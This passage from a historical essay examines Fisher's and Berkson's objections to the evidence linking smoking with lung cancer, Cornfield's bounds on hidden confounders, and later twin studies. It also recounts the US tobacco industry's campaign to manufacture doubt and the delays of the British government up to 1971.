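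Fisher too quickly dismissed two of the strongest findings, the dose-response relationship and the lower death rates of men who had quit. He said these facts only restated the main association, and that any theory that explained it would explain them too. A gene that made people smoke more and also raised their risk of cancer could explain the dose-response relationship. But a man's genes stay the same when he quits, so the theory can explain the lower death rates only if the men who quit had safer genes all along.

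The rise in lung cancer over time was a bigger problem for the genetic explanation. Lung cancer deaths had soared within a few decades, and a population's genes barely change in that time. When a correspondent raised this with Fisher in 1957, he agreed that genes could not explain the rise. But he argued that smoking could not explain it either, because over the previous fifty years women had increased their smoking more than men, while lung cancer had increased faster in men.

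Fisher's reply does not account for the delay between taking up smoking and dying of lung cancer. According to Peto, smoking was rare among men until the First World War and among women until about 30 years later. Women who took up cigarettes in the 1940s would hardly have begun to die of lung cancer by 1957.

In 1971 the Royal College of Physicians called the rise in death rates the chief reason for rejecting the genetic hypothesis. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of modern statistical methods, also describes Fisher's hypothesis as effectively refuted by the trends. But Burch (1977) pointed out in *The Biology of Cancer*, a letter defending his book on the subject, that recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in men and women, despite that 30-year gap. This is a problem for the smoking explanation if the whole recorded rise was real. However, better diagnosis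 would have raised the figures for both sexes in the same years, and Peto accepted that it had exaggerated the increase. Smoking would then account for the much larger rise in men.

### Why Fisher resisted

Fisher disliked health publicity at least as much as weak inference. A 1957 note in the *British Medical Journal* called for "all the modern devices of publicity" to warn people about smoking, which Fisher compared to wartime propaganda. He thought it quite rational for a smoker to quit as a kind of insurance against a danger nobody could measure. But he thought it wrong to use public money to frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers before anyone was certain, since many of them would find the habit hard to break.

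Fisher's concern about needless fear was legitimate, because the campaign would have caused a lot of misery for nothing if cigarettes had turned out to be harmless. But smokers could only take out the insurance he described if someone told them about the danger. He weighed the harm of a false alarm but gave little attention to the harm of silence, which in this case was much greater.

*When Genius Errs* (Stolley, 1991), a critical review of Fisher's work on smoking, notes that he was a smoker and a consultant to the tobacco industry. Stolley thinks both may have influenced him, but also faults him for failing to look at all the data. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive and did not set out to mislead anyone. The post adds Fisher's conservative politics as a possible factor.

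Probably all of these played a part. The industry was glad to have such a distinguished sceptic, but the payments he received are not evidence either way on whether a gene could explain the data.

### Berkson and the people who join studies

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, objected to how studies selected their subjects. In 1946 he had shown that if two conditions each make people more likely to enter hospital, they can seem linked among hospital patients even when they are unrelated in the general population. This was a reason to distrust case-control studies that took their controls from hospitals, as Doll and Hill's did.

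Cohort studies recruit people outside hospital, but they have a selection problem too, because the people who join are not a random sample. Korteweg discussed this in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* (1956), before Hammond and Horn had finished their study. In 1958 Berkson suggested that the non-smokers in these studies might be unusually healthy people, whom he called "biologically self-protective".

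Recruitment alone could create a false link between smoking and death. Suppose smoking is harmless and a study recruits 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers. Twenty of the smokers are already dying when they join, but the dying non-smokers all decline to take part. The smokers will have 20 extra deaths in the first year or two. After that, the two groups will die at the same rate, so a link caused by recruitment should fade as the study goes on.

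In the actual studies, the link between smoking and lung cancer was stronger in the later years than in the earlier ones. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, singles out this reply to Berkson as an especially clear comparison of what each theory predicts. The finding rules out the idea that the result came from men who were already ill, but it does not rule out Fisher's explanation, that smokers and non-smokers differ in some lasting way.

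### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

*Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel, Hammond and colleagues, 1959) put Fisher's objection in a form that allowed a calculation. Its lead author was the American statistician Jerome Cornfield. Two of his five co-authors, Hammond and Wynder, were hardly neutral, since they had run studies that were under attack, but anyone can check the algebra.

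Cornfield and his colleagues did not try to prove that no hidden factor existed. They asked how strong one would have to be to explain the whole association. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor, X, does all the damage. A share *s* of smokers have X, and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers have it. People with X have a risk *a* of lung cancer and people without it have a lower risk *b*, whether or not they smoke. Then:

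- The smokers' risk is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.
- The non-smokers' risk is *na* + (1 − *n*)*b*.

Let *k* be the number of times more common X is among smokers, so that *k* = *s*/*n*. Multiplying the non-smokers' risk by *k* gives *sa* + (*k* − *s*)*b*, because *kn* = *s*. This exceeds the smokers' risk by (*k* − 1)*b*, which cannot be negative, so the smokers' risk is at most *k* times the non-smokers' risk. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and X alone is responsible, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

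Even nine times is enough only if *b* is zero, meaning that nobody without X ever gets lung cancer. A few invented examples show how quickly the effect shrinks when *b* is greater than zero.

| Smokers with X | Non-smokers with X | How much X multiplies the risk | Apparent relative risk of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 20% | 10 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 8.3 |
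| 90% | 10% | Nobody gets lung cancer without X | 9.0 |

In the third row, X is nine times as common among smokers and makes cancer ten times as likely, but produces only about half of a ninefold risk.

The limit also restricts how common X can be among non-smokers. Since at most 100 percent of smokers can have it, no more than about 11 percent of non-smokers can. The heaviest smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be at least 60 times as common among them, and fewer than 2 percent of non-smokers could have it.

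The second condition is that X must multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. The smokers' risk is an average of *a* and *b*, so it cannot exceed *a*, and the non-smokers' risk cannot be lower than *b*. The ratio between them therefore cannot exceed *a*/*b*. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) traces this condition to a 1978 paper.

Fisher might have replied that genes are not simply present or absent, or that several factors could act together. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, answered both points with a formula that covers any number of hidden factors of any kind. If the factors are at most *k* times as common among smokers and multiply the risk by at most *m*, they can produce a relative risk of at most *km*/(*k* + *m* − 1). Ding and VanderWeele applied the formula to Hammond and Horn's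 relative risk of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer. A hidden cause with *k* and *m* both equal to 10.73 could produce a relative risk of only 5.63. To explain the full 10.73, *k* and *m*, if equal, would have to be about 21.

None of this proves that the hidden cause X does not exist, as *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for researchers, points out, but it shows what a sceptic would have to find. In 1959 nobody could suggest a trait that was nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and also multiplied the risk of lung cancer, let alone one that increased with each extra pack and became much more common within a generation.

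The argument is also much weaker for harms with a smaller relative risk. Hammond and Horn found a relative risk of only 1.7 for coronary disease. A 1959 study of smokers' personalities found that bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Cornfield's test therefore could not rule out bad temper as the hidden cause of smokers' heart attacks, if it raised the risk enough. Doubts in 1964 about whether smoking caused coronary disease were more reasonable than doubts about whether it caused lung cancer.

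The inequality also doesn't deal with other errors, such as unreliable answers or biased recruitment. Cornfield and his colleagues addressed those objections one at a time with other evidence. They accepted that more research was needed, but rejected the idea that scientists must wait for all the evidence before judging what they already know. They also suspected that people would have accepted the same findings about a new product with no large industry behind it.

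### What twin and genetic studies found later

Fisher was right that genes matter. Relatives of people with lung cancer have about twice the usual risk, according to *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk*. This is partly because smoking runs in families, but the risk is also higher among relatives who have never smoked. As he predicted, geneticists have found variants linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. They are on chromosome 15, and each copy raises the risk by roughly 30 percent. A doubling or a 30 percent increase is far too small to produce a tenfold difference between smokers and non-smokers.

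The most direct test of the theory that genes cause both smoking and lung cancer comes from identical twins who differ in their smoking. Because they have the same genes, the theory predicts that the twin who smoked should be no more likely to get lung cancer than the twin who didn't. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues reported on about 115,000 Nordic twins whose smoking habits were recorded before any of them got cancer. Among identical pairs in which only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the other, though there were few such pairs and the plausible range runs from about 2 to 14 times. The figure for non-identical pairs was 5.0, so the gap was no smaller between twins who share all their genes than between twins who share about half.

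The same study found that genes influence which smokers get lung cancer, which may partly explain why some heavy smokers reach ninety. But smokers can't easily learn whether their own genes lower their risk. *A model of gene-gene and gene-environment interactions*, an analysis of earlier twin data, concluded that smoking dominates the risk across the population. To identify every smoker who would get lung cancer, a genetic test would have to put at least 95 percent of people in the high-risk group.

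## The US tobacco industry's campaign of funded doubt

Fisher and Berkson had honest doubts, though both eventually became paid consultants to the tobacco industry. From the end of 1953, American cigarette companies spent money to keep such doubts in front of the public, and they continued long after most scientists had stopped sharing those doubts.

The fullest account of the campaign is *United States’ Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* (2004), the testimony of a historian who was an expert witness for the US government when it sued the tobacco companies. Brandt was arguing for one side, and he makes mistakes about the early studies. For example, he says Doll and Hill hid the diagnoses from their interviewers, which they mostly failed to do. But his case rests on the industry's own documents, many of which became public through lawsuits, and he quotes them at length.

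### The Plaza Hotel, December 1953

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* ran the article "Cancer by the Carton", and other magazines followed with reports of the new studies. Cigarette sales and tobacco share prices fell. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, invited the heads of the other companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953. They had not met as a group since 1939, after a conviction for price fixing, and they worried that another meeting would look like another breach of antitrust law. Liggett was the only major company that did not attend.

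The executives had come to hear John Hill of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Hill had given up smoking in the 1940s. The executives wanted a "Committee for Public Information" to defend cigarettes, but Hill thought that simply calling the harm unproven would look self-interested. He advised them to fund research instead and to put the word "Research" in the committee's name. The company heads approved the plan on 28 December.

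Hill and Knowlton's first assessment for its clients began: "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it". The firm expected scientific doubts to last a long time, and thought smokers needed relief from guilty fear in the meantime. It also warned the companies not to compete by hinting that one brand was less risky than another. Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown and Williamson, wrote on 15 December that cancer research could be only half of the answer and public relations was the other half. He thought one of the hardest problems would be "how to handle significantly negative research results".

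Hartnett's remark looks more suspicious because he became the first chairman of the research committee, which had not yet funded any studies. It could still be innocent, since any company would want to plan for bad news.

### Earlier models

Hill and Knowlton worked for American distillers before it worked for cigarette companies, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* (Bartlett, Garry and McCambridge, 2023).

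The sugar industry offered a closer model. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, describe how sugar companies set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943. In its 1950 annual report, the foundation acknowledged evidence linking sugar to tooth decay and stated that its dental research aimed to control decay by means other than eating less carbohydrate. In 1949 the industry put the foundation under a new Sugar Association, alongside a separate publicity arm. The tobacco companies reached a similar arrangement in 1958. They also hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as associate scientific director of their own research committee.

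The sugar companies paid for research into ways of living with the harm sugar did to teeth, which they did not deny. This steered attention away from the obvious remedy of eating less sugar. The cigarette companies used a similar method to dispute that smoking was harmful.

### The "Frank Statement"

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement written by Hill and Knowlton. It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people.

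The companies argued that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that there was no proof that smoking was one. They also said that the statistics could apply equally well to many other features of modern life. They accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration ...", and promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

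Some of the industry's argument was fair in January 1954, because results from the cohort studies were not yet out and some respectable scientists disagreed. Whether there was "no proof" depended on what counted as proof. Four months earlier, Joseph Garland, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had written that the evidence was strong enough to be proof "within the everyday meaning of the word".

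The promises are easier to judge than the argument because we know what the companies did next. They never withdrew the pledge, and Hartnett reaffirmed it on the committee's behalf in 1958.

### The research committee and the Tobacco Institute

Several researchers had urged the industry to give its money to an independent body, such as the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society. The companies instead created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they controlled. Its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. Company lawyers oversaw the committee's work with lawsuits in mind, and Hill and Knowlton staff sat in on meetings of its scientific advisory board until 1964.

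The scientific director was Clarence Little, a biologist and former president of two universities who had founded a well-known research laboratory. When the committee introduced him to the press in 1954, he called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". Like Fisher, he thought cancer arose mainly from a person's constitution. Little probably believed what he said, which made him more useful to the companies than a scientist paid to change his mind.

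By 1956 some executives wanted to attack the industry's critics more openly, but the scientific advisory board strongly opposed being drawn in. So in 1958 the companies founded the Tobacco Institute, a trade association that could lobby and run publicity while the committee looked neutral. A lawyer for the Institute wrote that it would keep Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The lawyers wanted him untainted because they saw him as a possible witness in court.

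The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and closed in the late 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The Tobacco Institute had 70 lobbyists by 1978.

### How the companies kept the question open

The committee paid for real science. Outside scientists awarded most of the grants, and some results appeared in good journals. In a 1970 newspaper advertisement, the Tobacco Institute boasted of 1,115 reports from research the industry had financed. Most of this work was about the basic biology of cancer, which was worth studying but could not show whether cigarettes caused the disease. Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer, explained the attraction in 1968, saying that studying the disease "keeps constantly alive the argument" that it was too early to concentrate on tobacco.

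Little cited each gap in the evidence as a reason to ask for more. He dismissed the population studies as merely statistical, although other kinds of evidence were accumulating. In 1957 the pathologist Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues published a study of lung tissue from autopsies. Their microscopists made some 30,000 examinations without knowing who had smoked, and the findings were consistent with the theory that cigarettes cause cancer. When Burney reviewed the population, tissue and animal evidence in 1959, Little replied that the conclusions relied almost entirely on old statistical reports. Charles Cameron of the American Cancer Society had asked in 1956 what proof would satisfy such critics. He said that if they wanted a controlled experiment that gave people lung cancer, he hoped nobody would ever do it.

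The companies also made sure journalists heard from them whenever the evidence was in the news. Hill and Knowlton learned what was in Burney's 1959 article before it appeared, and had statements ready from Little and the president of the Tobacco Institute. The firm noted with satisfaction that reporters included the industry's comments in their stories. Journalists ordinarily quote both sides, which is usually fair, but readers couldn't tell from two quotations of equal length that one side represented most of the experts.

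Doctors and dentists received a free newsletter, *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000. In 1968 Carl Thompson, a Hill and Knowlton executive, advised that the best stories for it cast doubt on cause and effect, and that headlines should call out "Controversy! Other factors! Unknowns!" The same year, *True* magazine published an article called "To Smoke or Not to Smoke – That is Still the Question". Brown and Williamson had paid the writer $500, and the Tobacco Institute spent $500,000 to publicise the article and distribute a million copies. Readers did not know about either payment until *Consumer Reports* exposed the arrangement.

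The last step was to turn the risk into a matter of personal choice. Little defended each person's right to set "his own level or threshold of convincibility". Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, later described the industry as promoting the public's right to smoke without urging anyone to start. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), a history of the industry's tactics, argues that once people accept that the science is uncertain, responsibility for the risk passes to the individual. But the appeals to uncertainty and personal choice conflict, because a smoker can knowingly choose a risk only if someone has told him about it, and the companies were telling him that nobody had shown there was one.

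### What the companies wrote in private

Brandt sets the industry's public statements against papers that its own staff wrote at about the same time.

| Years | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Hahn, American Tobacco: nobody has proved that smoking contributes to lung cancer | Claude Teague, a scientist at R. J. Reynolds: clinical studies "tend to confirm" the link with heavy, prolonged smoking |
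| 1959–60 | Research committee: tests have found nothing in smoke known to cause human cancer | Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds: eight of the hydrocarbons identified in the smoke cause cancer on mouse skin |
| 1962–63 | George Allen, Tobacco Institute: nobody knows what causes lung cancer | Rodgman: the evidence against cigarettes as a health hazard is "overwhelming" |
| 1968 | Tobacco Institute pamphlet: whether smoking is a health hazard is still an open question | William Kloepfer, the Institute's head of public relations: the industry could face a finding that its statements are "false or misleading" |
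| 1970–71 | Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris: "We do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" | Helmut Wakeham, the company's research director: the industry is interested in evidence that denies the charge |

Some rows are more damning than others. Teague was summarising published research, and a company president could honestly have disagreed with him in 1953. The statement about chemical tests was narrowly defensible because what causes cancer in mice does not always cause it in people. But it was misleading, because Rodgman had isolated benzpyrene from the smoke of ordinary Camel cigarettes by 1956 and recommended removing it and similar compounds.

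By 1962 the gap was much harder to excuse. Rodgman reviewed the evidence for his employer that year and found little that contradicted it. He also asked how a company that pleaded "not guilty" could justify withholding data about its smoke on the grounds that publication might hurt its business.

Three scientists from British tobacco companies had noticed the same gap in 1958, when they toured the United States and met company research directors, members of the committee's advisory board and outside experts. They reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer, in the sense that smoking was an indispensable link in the chain of events leading to the disease. The scientists had no obvious reason to exaggerate a conclusion so bad for their employers.

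A few people inside the industry wanted to change course. In July 1963, expecting the Surgeon General's committee to find against cigarettes, Yeaman proposed a lavishly funded, independent research body run with help from government and medical charities. He described the industry's existing research committee as "a public relations gesture". He thought his plan might make lawsuits harder to defend but was willing to take that risk. The companies did not adopt his plan.

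The most famous private paper is a 1969 proposal in which a Brown and Williamson executive wrote, "Doubt is our product", reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. The strategy was 15 years old by then, and the memo shows how openly people in the company discussed it. In 1972 Panzer described the strategy more fully, writing that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He called this a "holding strategy" that had worked well in court and slowed political defeat but was failing with the public.

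### What Americans believed

Gallup first asked Americans in January 1954 whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The figures below come from Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*.

| Date | Yes (%) | No (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39 | 29 | 27 |
| June–July 1957 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| July 1958 | 44 | 30 | 26 |
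| June 1959 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| June 1962 | 47 | 24 | 29 |
| July 1963 | 53 | 22 | 25 |
| March 1964 | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| July 1969 | 67 | 12 | 17 |
| April 1972 | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| August 1977 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| July 1990 | 94 | 3 | 2 |

In June 1954, 90 percent of Americans said they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39 percent thought that it did. Belief was no higher in June 1962 than in the summer of 1957, although the evidence had become much stronger. It then rose nine points in the eight months that spanned the Surgeon General's report. Smaller changes mean little, since the answers swung 11 points between 1958 and 1959 for no obvious reason.

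This is the pattern we would expect if the campaign worked, but the polls cannot show that it did. Gallup first asked the question in the month the "Frank Statement" appeared, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. There is also no unexposed population to compare with. Canadians gave similar answers (38 percent in 1954 and 54 percent in 1963), but they read and watched much of the same media.

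Factors other than the industry's campaign could have kept people from believing that smoking was harmful. Smokers, who made up more than 40 percent of adults, had reason to hope the studies were wrong. Filter cigarettes, which the companies advertised heavily, gave the impression that any problem had already been solved. The British government was slow to act even without a public campaign of this kind.

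The lung cancer series does not separate smokers from non-smokers. On a related question in the early 2000s, Gallup found that 88 percent of people who had not smoked in the past week called smoking "very harmful", compared with 62 percent of those who had. Advertising could produce this gap, but so could wishful thinking. People who become convinced of the danger are also more likely to quit, so those who still smoke tend to be less worried.

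In the Tobacco Institute's own 1970 poll, Panzer reported, 52 percent of the public thought cigarettes were only one of many causes of smokers' extra illnesses. Of those who believed that smokers were ill more often, half accepted the constitutional explanation, that smokers were a different sort of person to begin with. This is the best evidence that the industry's particular arguments had reached the public, since few people would have come up with the constitutional theory on their own. The 52 percent were partly right, though, because smokers' illnesses do have other causes, as even the Surgeon General's committee said.

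Believing that smoking caused cancer did not make people stop. *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, Blizzard's review for Gallup, reports that the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 percent from 1944 to 1972, while belief in the link rose from about two in five to seven in ten. So the industry's campaign can't be credited with keeping all those people smoking. It more clearly helped the companies in courts and legislatures, where apparent doubt about the link was a reason not to act.

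### Telling funded doubt from ordinary doubt

Fisher's doubt was stubborn, as ordinary scientific doubt can be, but he had named a result, a strong link with inhaling, that would have supported the other side. In 1969, after fifteen years of cohort studies, animal experiments and autopsies, Little still said that nobody had demonstrated a causal relationship between smoking "and any disease". He never seems to have named a feasible result that would change his mind.

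The committee also applied different standards to evidence depending on whether it favoured tobacco. It attacked population studies that found harm, but told doctors in *Tobacco and Health* about a study that appeared to show that even people who smoked more than average could have lower-than-average death rates. Earl Newsom and Company, a public relations firm that reviewed the Council's annual reports for the industry in 1972, noticed the same inconsistency on animal research. When an experiment seemed favourable to tobacco, Little either praised the use of animals or did not comment on it. When it seemed unfavourable, he reminded readers of the limits of animal experiments.

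Another sign is that the research avoids the disputed question. In 1974 Alexander Spears of Lorillard wrote that the industry's joint research programmes served public relations, politics and legal defence more than specific scientific goals. In 1979 Thomas Osdene of Philip Morris listed subjects to avoid in long-term studies, including any "attempt to relate human disease to smoking". The grants may have paid for excellent work on cancer, but a company that sincerely doubted that smoking was harmful would have had a strong reason to test the question, because a negative result would have been extremely valuable to it.

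The strongest sign of bad faith is a difference between what people say in public and in private, as with Rodgman's reports and the Institute's advertisements. It is also the hardest to use, because outsiders could not see it at the time. An observer in 1960 could see who ran the committee, read both sets of comments on the evidence, and notice that the committee had produced no findings against the link. These facts justified suspicion but hardly proved bad faith.

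Paying for research is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The American Cancer Society, which wanted people to stop smoking, employed Hammond. The European Environment Agency argues that companies are simply more likely than public health groups to be able to afford a coordinated effort. A paid doubter can also be right. Little's objection about the inhalation experiments on animals was correct, and researchers had to answer it whoever was paying him.

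## Britain, 1950 to 1971: delay without a public campaign of doubt

In 1971, British cigarette packets carried a health warning for the first time, 21 years after Doll and Hill's first study and six years after the American labelling law. British companies had run nothing like the publicity campaign that Hill and Knowlton designed for American companies, so Britain is a good place to look for other causes of delay. The historian Virginia Berridge searched cabinet and Ministry of Health papers for these causes in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* (2006).

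### An industry that worked with the government

The largest British company, Imperial Tobacco, had been close to government since the Second World War, when the state controlled the tobacco supply and put a leaf merchant, Sir Alexander Maxwell, in charge of it. Doll and Hill's findings astonished Imperial's board, which hoped to work with ministers on a cleaner cigarette. Clarence Little of the American research committee visited in 1956 and reported that the British companies did not know which studies their money had paid for. The British were uneasy about the Americans' fondness for public relations.

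The tobacco companies did have doubts, and they paid for research into them. In 1953 Maxwell told the Medical Research Council in a secret memo that he did not believe there was a true link between smoking and lung cancer. His committee offered £250,000 over seven years to find what it saw as the real causes. The Council could hardly accept money from an interested party, so the companies gave it to the government, which passed it on.

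The Ministry's cancer advisers received a report from Imperial's own statistician, Geoffrey Todd, alongside Doll and Hill's. A panel under the government actuary compared the two and decided in November 1953 that the association between smoking and lung cancer was real, with a "strong presumption" that smoking was the cause. But the panel was very cautious about Doll and Hill's estimates of death rates, because other factors, such as living in a town, might also contribute.

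### Why ministers said so little

Tobacco duty supplied about 16 percent of central government revenue in 1950. In January 1954 the health minister, Iain Macleod, wrote to a Treasury colleague that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". The next month he told Parliament that smoking was linked to lung cancer, but not in a simple way, and promised only more research. A Treasury official was pleased that the wording was "in no way dangerous or embarrassing" for the revenue. Macleod chain-smoked through the press conference, where he announced the tobacco industry's £250,000 donation. The newspapers reported the uncertainty and the industry's generosity, according to David Pollock, a former director of ASH, in the Royal College of Physicians' *Forty Fatal Years* (2002).

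In March 1956 Macleod's successor, Robin Turton, told the Commons that there was a causal connection between smoking and lung cancer, and the Treasury asked the Ministry whether something had changed. Sir John Hawton, the Ministry's most senior official, replied that the Treasury's interest was one reason the statements were so guarded. He thought it best to keep the subject "as quiet as we are allowed to". Harold Macmillan, then in charge of the Treasury, wanted to delay a further statement until after his budget. He wrote in his diary on 19 April that if people really believed smoking would give them lung cancer, "it's the end of the Budget!" In May the cabinet approved a milder draft, and Macmillan wrote: "I only hope it won't stop people smoking!"

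Besides money, another obstacle was officials' doubt about the evidence. The government's chief medical officer, Sir John Charles, wrote in 1953 that he wanted evidence "apart from the analogous or purely statistical". Another Ministry official cited the tobacco industry's report, the failure to find a carcinogen in tobacco and the effects of smoke pollution. When Ernest Wynder visited, the same official noted that Wynder was "far gone in enthusiasm" for the theory, and passed on a rumour that Wynder's father was a revivalist preacher who disapproved of tobacco. Charles's objection was reasonable in early 1953, before the results of the mouse experiment and the cohort studies, but much less so by 1957.

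Many politicians and doctors also feared "cancer phobia", a dread of cancer that could do more harm than the disease. Doctors could do little for most cancer patients, and frightened people might crowd into a health service that already cost more than ministers liked. Smoking also didn't suit the kind of campaign health officials knew how to run. Their campaigns usually addressed women and children, but most smokers were men. One civil servant pointed out that a good immunisation campaign showed results within months, whereas a campaign against smoking might take thirty or forty years, according to *Post war smoking policy in the UK*, an earlier paper by Berridge.

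Ministers also doubted that they should advise adults on their habits. R. A. Butler, a senior member of the cabinet, wrote in May 1956 that the government should not lightly assume "the odium of advising the general public on their personal tastes and habits" when the evidence was inconclusive. His objection seemed to depend on the state of the evidence, but in 1957, after the Medical Research Council had told ministers that smoking was a direct cause of lung cancer, a cabinet committee still concluded that the government should not intrude on personal responsibility.

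Smoking was so ordinary that it was hard to see as a danger. The chairman of the Ministry's cancer committee, a heavy smoker, was the only member to oppose the 1954 statement. Bradford Hill kept a box of cigarettes in his office for years after his studies appeared, because it would have been rude not to offer visitors one. As late as 1962 the cabinet secretary, Norman Brook, asked in amazement whether setting an example meant that prime ministers should not be seen smoking.

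### The rivalry with air pollution

Air pollution was a serious alternative explanation for lung cancer. A smog in London in 1952 had killed thousands of people, and lung cancer was more common in towns than in the countryside. The Labour MP Bessie Braddock argued in 1953 that smoking could not be the main cause, because people smoked all over the country.

By 1957 ministers were more worried about pollution than about cigarettes. In a draft statement, the Medical Research Council said that air pollution might cause up to 30 percent of lung cancers. Parliament had passed the Clean Air Act only the year before, and critics complained that it did little about industrial fumes. The cabinet committee thought the draft gave pollution "unwarranted prominence" and asked the Council to reconsider it. The Council dropped the figure from the published version.

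The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Fear of political embarrassment led to government cover up* (2002), an announcement of Berridge's findings, accuses governments of deliberately playing down pollution and shifting the blame to smoking. The motive was political, but the committee also had a scientific argument, since Doll and Hill had found no substantial difference in risk between non-smokers in London and in the countryside. Later evidence also supported treating smoking as the much larger cause. The pollution explanation gave sceptics an alternative to cigarettes in 1953, but in 1957 it gave ministers a reason to let the Council blame cigarettes more clearly.

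They were less willing to let the Council say what action should follow. Its draft had also said that the evidence was stronger than what people commonly accept as "the basis for definite action" in comparable matters, but Pollock reports that the published statement omitted this. Ministers left publicity to local councils and gave them no extra money. Officials showed the tobacco companies the ministerial statement in advance, so the companies had a detailed reply ready on the same day.

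Between 1956 and 1960 local councils and their education body spent less than £5,000 on warning people about smoking, while tobacco companies spent £38 million on advertising. In 1960 the cabinet decided that nothing more was necessary, because a pilot survey of 83 adults and 71 young people had found only one who had not heard of the link with lung cancer. But the American polls of the 1950s showed that people could hear of the link without believing it.

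### Doctors organise

Before the late 1950s, the only people outside government who consistently pressed ministers on smoking were a few MPs and Horace Joules, a London doctor who raised the subject on every advisory committee he sat on. Doll and Hill did not campaign. Hill thought it would make a young researcher look biased, and Doll was a member of the Communist Party until 1957.

In 1958 Charles Fletcher, a chest doctor who presented medical programmes on television, complained about the Ministry's complacency to George Godber, one of its medical officers. They agreed that each would separately approach Robert Platt, the new president of the Royal College of Physicians. Platt set up and chaired a committee. In a letter of July 1961, which Berridge attributes to Godber although the signature is unclear, the writer explained why officials wanted outside help. The writer thought that a large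 price rise would cut smoking more than anything else, but that pressure for it should come from the medical profession and "not from any official sources".

The committee's work also gave the Ministry an excuse to wait. In June 1961 the Scottish Office proposed a campaign aimed at the whole population, followed by a higher tax on cigarettes. The Ministry put the idea aside because the College's report was on its way.

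*Smoking and Health* came out on 7 March 1962. The College had hired a public relations consultant and held its first press conference, and the report sold 20,000 copies in six weeks. It listed eight alternative explanations for the link with lung cancer, including Fisher's genetic theory, and found that none fitted the facts as well as smoking. It also reported that a heavy smoker aged 35 had a 1 in 23 chance of dying within ten years, compared with 1 in 90 for a non-smoker, though the College noted that smoking did not account for all of the difference.

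The report added little new evidence, but it gave ministers a list of seven measures that they had to accept or reject. Pollock describes how a committee of civil servants assessed each one.

| The College's proposal | The civil servants' response |
|---|---|
| More public education | £50,000 over three years (the Scottish Office wanted £1 million) |
| Tighter limits on sales to children | Higher fines, but no change in the minimum age |
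| Restrictions on advertising | Voluntary limits, with the threat of a law in reserve |
| Less smoking in public places | Half-hearted interest |
| Higher tax on cigarettes | Rejected |
| Information on tar and nicotine | Rejected |
| Study of anti-smoking clinics | Some trials |

The civil servants had a fair reason to reject tar and nicotine figures, since the College admitted that it had no scientific basis for the proposal. Their case against taxation was weaker. Enoch Powell, the health minister, had argued in November 1961 that the government could cut smoking sharply through tax without losing revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that duty makes up 70 percent of the price of a packet, and the government adds enough duty to raise the price by 20 percent. The duty on each packet then rises from 70 to 90 percent of the old price, so if sales fall by 10 percent, revenue still rises by about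 16 percent. If publicity cut sales by the same amount without a tax rise, revenue would fall by 10 percent.

The Treasury therefore had a financial reason to fear successful publicity, but not to fear a moderate tax rise. It opposed the rise anyway, saying it would be unfair to the poor, push up wage claims and encourage evasion. Powell thought health education without higher duty was "merely humbug", but the government chose health education. Lord Hailsham, who chaired the ministers' committee and privately favoured much stronger action, told the companies that the government did not want "any catastrophic change in smoking habits".

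### Voluntary agreements

Hailsham did persuade the companies to apply the television advertising code to their other advertisements. The code discouraged "hero appeal". Under the advice given to advertising agencies, they could show a cricketer leaving a village pitch, but not one leaving Lord's, the country's most famous ground, after scoring a century (O'Neill and Greenwood, *Bringing you the best*, 2022).

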